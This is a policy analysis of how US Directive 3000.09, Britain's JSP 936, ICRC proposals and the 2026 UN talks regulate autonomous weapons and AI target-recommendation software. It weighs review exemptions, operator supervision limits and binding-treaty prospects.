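Before formal development, an autonomous weapon normally needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It needs approval again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering.

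The early review mostly covers design and plans. The officials check that the weapon limits its engagements in time and area, that its design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, that a test plan exists, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. The later review requires that tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions and that its displays, training and procedures have been shown to work for the people who will use it.

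A later version needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. This is a sensible precaution against distribution shift, but officials have to decide how much difference is enough. For example, a team might retrain the launcher recogniser every week to keep up with new camouflage. If each retraining counted as a substantial change, the team would need about 50 pairs of reviews a year, but if none did, the weapon in use after a year could be very different from the one approved.

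Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode.
2. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, provided they select only materiel, meaning equipment as opposed to people.
3. Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by engaging only materiel.
4. Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, which could include some jammers.

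Exempt weapons still need testing, a legal review and the usual purchasing approvals. The department's purchasing rules are supposed to make each programme record why its exemption applies. Commanders need specific approval to use or modify an exempt weapon for a role outside the exemption.

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The directive sets no expiry date for a waiver. The main testing requirements are in a separate section that the waiver clause does not mention, so a weapon that skips the review should still be tested, though the senior officials would not have to look at the results.

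### A drone, a ship and a list of targets

Applied to systems like those in the earlier cases, the directive gives these results:

| System | Status under the directive | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that homes on a truck its pilot has marked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Drone that searches a road and dives on any launcher it recognises | Autonomous | Yes, before development and before fielding |
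| Ship's defence that fires at incoming missiles unless the crew stops it | Operator-supervised, defending a crewed ship | No |
| Target-ranking function built into a weapon that fires only at targets an operator selects | Part of a semi-autonomous weapon | No |
| Separate planning program that ranks targets for approval | Not a weapon system | No, and the directive does not apply |

The two drones could carry the same camera, warhead and recogniser. A software update could turn the first into the second, and the directive would then require a review because the operator would no longer choose the truck. Some systems are harder to classify, such as the software described by the Ukrainian pilot Mex, which adjusts to a car near the point he has marked. If there is one car on the road, he has clearly selected it, but if three are close together, he has arguably selected only some car in that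 area.

The ship's exemption makes sense because its target is a missile, the crew has only seconds, and a long review could leave sailors without a defence they need. But the exemption depends on the crew being able to stop a mistake. In the earlier example of a missile skimming the sea, the crew would have at most 39 seconds to recognise a false alarm. A system whose crew cannot intervene in time does not meet the directive's definition of "operator-supervised", and so should lose the exemption. The directive does not set a minimum success rate for crews in tests of whether they can intervene in time.

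The exemption also depends on the weapon's purpose, not on the worst thing it could hit. A ship's interceptor can destroy an airliner, as one from the Vincennes did after a person ordered the launch. The severity of possible harm affects the engineering, because the directive requires programmes to follow MIL-STD-882E, but it doesn't determine whether the senior officials review the weapon.

The planning program can do more harm than either drone because it can put hundreds of wrong targets on a list. The directive does not cover it because a person approves each target and the program is not itself a weapon. Maven appears to be outside the directive for the same reasons. Someone still has to buy and approve such software, so a review under the ordinary purchasing rules becomes the main opportunity to ask whether people can supervise it.

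### What the purchasing rules ask of a targeting program

In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main route for buying software. They imagined a program that combines pictures, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to an operator, and compared it with a conventional program that plans fuel-efficient flights. For each, they traced the planning documents and decisions that the rules would require from its managers. Because both programs followed the same pathway, the comparison helped separate gaps specific to AI from general vagueness in the rules.

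They rated the guidance on data, testing, cybersecurity, maintenance and human oversight as explicit, partial or absent. For the targeting program, the guidance was explicit on testing and partial on the other four. Even on testing, the useful detail came from supplementary guidance that a program office might overlook.

The Pentagon's guidance on human oversight covers accountability, limits on intended use and the ability to govern the system. But no standard review gate or decision criterion in the pathway requires a program to show that it meets these principles. A manager could apparently finish planning without any evidence that operators reject bad recommendations, though a careful program office might collect it anyway.

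The study also found that the rules do not clearly require a program to record which data, model and settings produced each software release. Without that record, engineers might be unable to tell after a mistaken strike whether the cause was corrupted training data, a compromised model or an attack on the code. The Pentagon already had trouble establishing even whether AI had contributed to a particular strike in 2024.

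Lugo and Davis studied rules rather than actual programs, so they cannot say how often offices neglect oversight. One analyst, who has worked in defence acquisition, assigned all the ratings, and another might have rated some differently. The study also stops at the end of planning. Its list of principal documents does not include Directive 3000.09, which would add requirements if the software were part of a weapon. These limits matter less for the finding on oversight than for an estimate of risk, because anyone can check whether the published rules contain a gate.

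They recommend a branch of the pathway for AI and more detailed planning documents. A trial with planted wrong targets, like the one that could test Lavender's reviewers, would be a useful addition for human oversight. Managers would have to report the result before the program could go into use.

### A revision that has not appeared

Trump's June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to revise Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. By early December no revised version appeared to have been published, so the 2023 edition remains the latest public text and it is unclear what the Pentagon has changed, if anything.

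*Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) describes the president directing the armed forces and security agencies to adopt AI faster, and the order was part of that push. A revision with that aim could shorten the senior review or widen its exemptions. It could also clarify the rules, which would save time for programmes that now have to argue about which category they belong to. Yearly reviews make sense for a technology that changes this quickly, but a contractor that needs several years to build a weapon might have to meet several versions of the rules.

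The most important choice is whether the rules should cover software that recommends targets. The argument for covering it is that human approval may have little effect, as the accounts of Lavender suggest. Under the current definitions, a supplier can avoid the senior review by adding an approval button, even if nobody has the time or information to use it well.

One argument against requiring senior approval for decision aids is the number of reviews. Decision aids include maps, databases and programs that summarise reports, and any of them can influence an attack. If 100 such programs each had a substantial update every month, the same few officials would face 1,200 updates a year. They would probably approve most of them after a glance, repeating the problem of cursory approval at a higher rank. A definition broad enough to include these aids could also let an officer who approved a bad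 target blame an "autonomous weapon" for the decision.

*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favours updating the existing definitions over rewriting them entirely. One way to tighten them would be to state what an operator must do before a target counts as "selected by an operator". The rule could require enough time to examine the target, access to the evidence behind the recommendation, and a real option to refuse. A weapon whose operator merely clicked through a list would then count as autonomous, even if its manual described it differently.

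That change would cover a weapon with a meaningless approval button, but not a separate planning program such as Maven, because the directive applies only to weapon systems. A separate review that depended on severity would be better for such programs than broadening the definition of "weapon". It could apply to any software that nominates people or places for lethal attack, but not to software that only draws maps.

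### The British rules

Britain's policy, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, applies to all defence projects that include AI, whatever their purpose. It therefore covers the launcher recogniser both when it steers a drone and when it draws boxes on an analyst's screen. In a 2025 report, the Ministry of Defence described JSP 936 as its principal framework for adopting AI safely.

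The UK MoD does not publish a list of acceptable and unacceptable systems. It holds that compliance depends on how a system does something rather than what it does, and considers it more likely than not that developers could make any given concept safe and responsible. The policy is based on "meaningful human control", which people exercise through "context-appropriate" involvement. That term leaves about as much room for interpretation as the US directive's "appropriate levels", although "meaningful human control" sounds stronger because control implies that a person can stop the machine as well as judge when to use it.

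The ministry suggests that organisations putting the policy into practice make assessing ethical risk one of their priorities. Each organisation has to nominate a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and UK Defence Journal reports that every major one has done so. The officer oversees compliance with the ministry's ethical principles, which include human responsibility, reliability and reducing harm. The ministry wants organisations to add these checks to their existing safety and approval processes instead of creating parallel ones.

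The US decides which systems need senior review by their autonomy, while British policy comes closer to basing scrutiny on the consequences of a system's use. A program that ranks targets gets no senior review in the US because a person approves its output. In Britain it needs scrutiny because it contains AI, and an honest assessment should rate it as far riskier than a program that answers questions about pay, though neither fires a weapon. If the approver's seniority rises with that rating, the target-ranking program will go to a more senior person than the pay program.

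The British approach also has weaknesses. In November 2024 the ministry described its policy as in many ways an "ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Its framework for managing ethical risk was preliminary and available only inside the department, so outsiders cannot check how a particular targeting program is rated or whether a high rating has ever stopped one. The American directive has a narrower scope, but anyone can read which officials must approve a weapon and what they must verify.

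The different starting points also affect how the policies treat older technology. The American directive covers rule-based air defence because it can fire by itself. The British policy on AI might not, depending on how officials interpret "AI", although other British safety rules would apply. Patriot and Aegis have shot down friendly aircraft without using machine learning, so a rule based on consequences would ideally cover both rule-based and machine-learning software.

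### Limits set before launch

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war and helps people affected by conflict, wants binding international limits. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that the user of any autonomous weapon gives it a general "target profile", such as the shape or heat signature of a type of vehicle, but doesn't know exactly what it will hit, where or when. To comply with the law, a commander must therefore judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and for the whole time it is active, and strict limits reduce how much the commander has to judge.

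The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly, because a person's legal status can change quickly, for instance when they surrender. It would also ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. For all other autonomous weapons, it would limit the type of target and the duration, geographical scope and scale of use, and allow their use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present.

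Suppose the launcher recogniser wrongly flags one civilian vehicle in 1,000 and the errors are independent. The public road carries 600 civilian vehicles an hour, and a guarded military track carries 20.

| Where and how long the drone searches | Civilian vehicles seen | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|---|
| Public road, ten hours | 6,000 | 99.8% |
| Public road, one hour | 600 | 45% |
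| Public road, ten minutes | 100 | 10% |
| Military track, one hour | 20 | 2% |

The software is the same in every row. The operator can reduce the danger about fiftyfold by choosing the place and time, without improving the neural network. These limits also make the drone less militarily useful, since one that searches for ten minutes will miss launchers that arrive later.

Limiting the number of engagements reduces the harm an error can cause. A drone with one warhead can make only one mistaken strike, but a force that launches 100 of them can make 100, perhaps all from the same flaw. The limit therefore needs to apply to the whole operation. A sensible rule might allow three strikes and then require a person to examine the results before the remaining drones continue.

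The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* suggests limiting targets to things that are military by nature. Missiles, missile launchers, radars and warships would qualify. An ordinary truck that soldiers are using to carry shells would not, because only its use makes it a military target and a camera may not be able to detect that use. The ICRC considers its proposals in line with current practice, which is broadly right for ship defences and similar weapons, since forces mostly use them against missiles and under supervision. The limit would restrict a drone that hunts supply trucks behind the front much more.

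The ban on unpredictable weapons will be harder to apply. The ICRC's example of such a weapon is a machine-learning system whose functioning changes after activation. A network that stays fixed is more predictable, but nobody can fully explain its outputs. A strict reading of the ban would cover nearly every weapon that relies on a neural network to select targets, while a looser one would allow those with good test results in the conditions of use.

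Like the American directive, the ICRC paper leaves out decision-support systems, so its proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would not cover Lavender, which reportedly scored people as targets but left approval to officers. The ban also would not cover a homing drone whose pilot has chosen the target. The ICRC counts mines as simple autonomous weapons, but the American directive excludes them.

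### Time, information and a way to stop

Limits set before launch cannot account for a school bus that arrives afterwards, so the ICRC also calls for effective supervision, timely intervention and a way to deactivate the weapon. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that human input at earlier stages cannot substitute for control during use, and that designers may have to make systems run at human speed. This argument conflicts with the most permissive reading of the American directive, under which people might exercise all the necessary judgment through good planning.

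Whether a supervisor has enough time to check each target depends partly on the number of drones. Suppose one person supervises ten drones, each of which proposes a target every five minutes, and a proper check takes 40 seconds. The supervisor would have 400 seconds of checks to do every 300 seconds. With seven drones, the checks would take 280 seconds, leaving almost no time for anything unusual. A force could set a limit on drones per supervisor during testing and make the software hold back further proposals when the queue is full, so that the supervisor does not fall behind.

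The operator also needs information that could reveal the error. Grounded Curiosity stresses the need to understand both the weapon and its surroundings. In the earlier cases, the missing facts were whether the identification system was working, whether the aircraft was climbing, and when someone had last confirmed what a building was for.

A ship with 39 seconds to act cannot operate at human speed, so it has to rely more on limits on targets and area, for example by letting the system fire automatically only at objects moving faster than any airliner. In 2020, the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute recommended combining controls on the weapon itself, on where a force uses it and on how people interact with it. If one kind of control is weak, a commander can tighten the others.

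An abort button needs a working link, and a homing drone is most useful when jamming has cut the link, so designers have to decide in advance what the weapon does without one. The ICRC accepts self-destruction or self-neutralisation where necessary, such as a timer that disarms the warhead. The drone could also be set to attack only if it still has a continuous lock on the vehicle its pilot marked, and otherwise to fly to an empty field. Either rule would waste some drones. I think that loss is affordable at $500 each, but soldiers who needed the strike might object.

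### The UN talks after November 2026

International talks have not produced binding rules on AI in weapons targeting and fire control. The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted binding rules by the end of 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the convention's review conference in Geneva start negotiations.

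The conference ended on 21 November without doing so. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to making it binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement but conceded that it might have fallen short. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument.

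Accounts differ on who blocked formal negotiations. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, blames Russia, while JURIST, in *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), blames both Russia and the United States. Under a consensus rule, either country's objection would have been enough to block them.

The new agreement gives the talks a task and a date, which is better than another open-ended discussion. But any accord in 2028 will need the consent of the same governments, and by then many more forces may have these weapons. The ICRC points out that some of the most effective bans, such as the one on blinding lasers, came before armies had used the weapons widely. That precedent applies better to weapons that target people than to missile defences, which navies have relied on for decades.

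Supporters could also negotiate outside the convention, as countries did to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997. This would avoid the veto, but the United States and Russia never joined the landmine treaty and would probably stay out of this one too. Such a treaty might still change what suppliers build and what allies will accept in joint operations.

### Whether strict rules help rivals

Governments that oppose binding rules fear losing an advantage. ABC News describes Russia and the United States as wanting more freedom to develop these weapons. The argument has some merit. If one side waits a year for approval while its enemy fields a jam-resistant drone, soldiers may die because they lack a similar weapon. Compliance would also be hard to verify, because a weapon that needs human permission to fire and one that does not can look identical from outside and differ by a few lines of code.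 A country that followed the rules might therefore face an enemy that only claimed to follow them.

An unreliable weapon does not help its owner much. In 2003, errors by the Patriot air defence system killed three airmen on its own side. An enemy who finds a flaw in target-recognition software can use decoys to make every weapon that uses it waste its warheads. Commanders may also stop using a weapon they distrust. Testing and review can find such faults before the enemy does, so part of the time they take goes towards making the weapon work.

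This reply is persuasive for failures that hurt the force itself but much weaker for failures that hurt others. A drone that hits military trucks 80 per cent of the time and civilian vans 2 per cent of the time may be an excellent weapon from its owner's point of view. Self-interest would lead the owner to fix the missed trucks before the strikes on vans. Limits that protect civilians therefore need the support of law as well as reliability, and they will sometimes prevent a force from destroying targets it otherwise could have.

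The advantage lost also depends on the rule. Banning weapons from hunting trucks removes a capability, while requiring tests of operators with planted errors mainly takes time. The American directive already exempts homing drones and most missile defences from senior review, and it has a waiver for emergencies. If the remaining reviews are too slow, the Pentagon could add reviewers to shorten the queue without lowering the standard.
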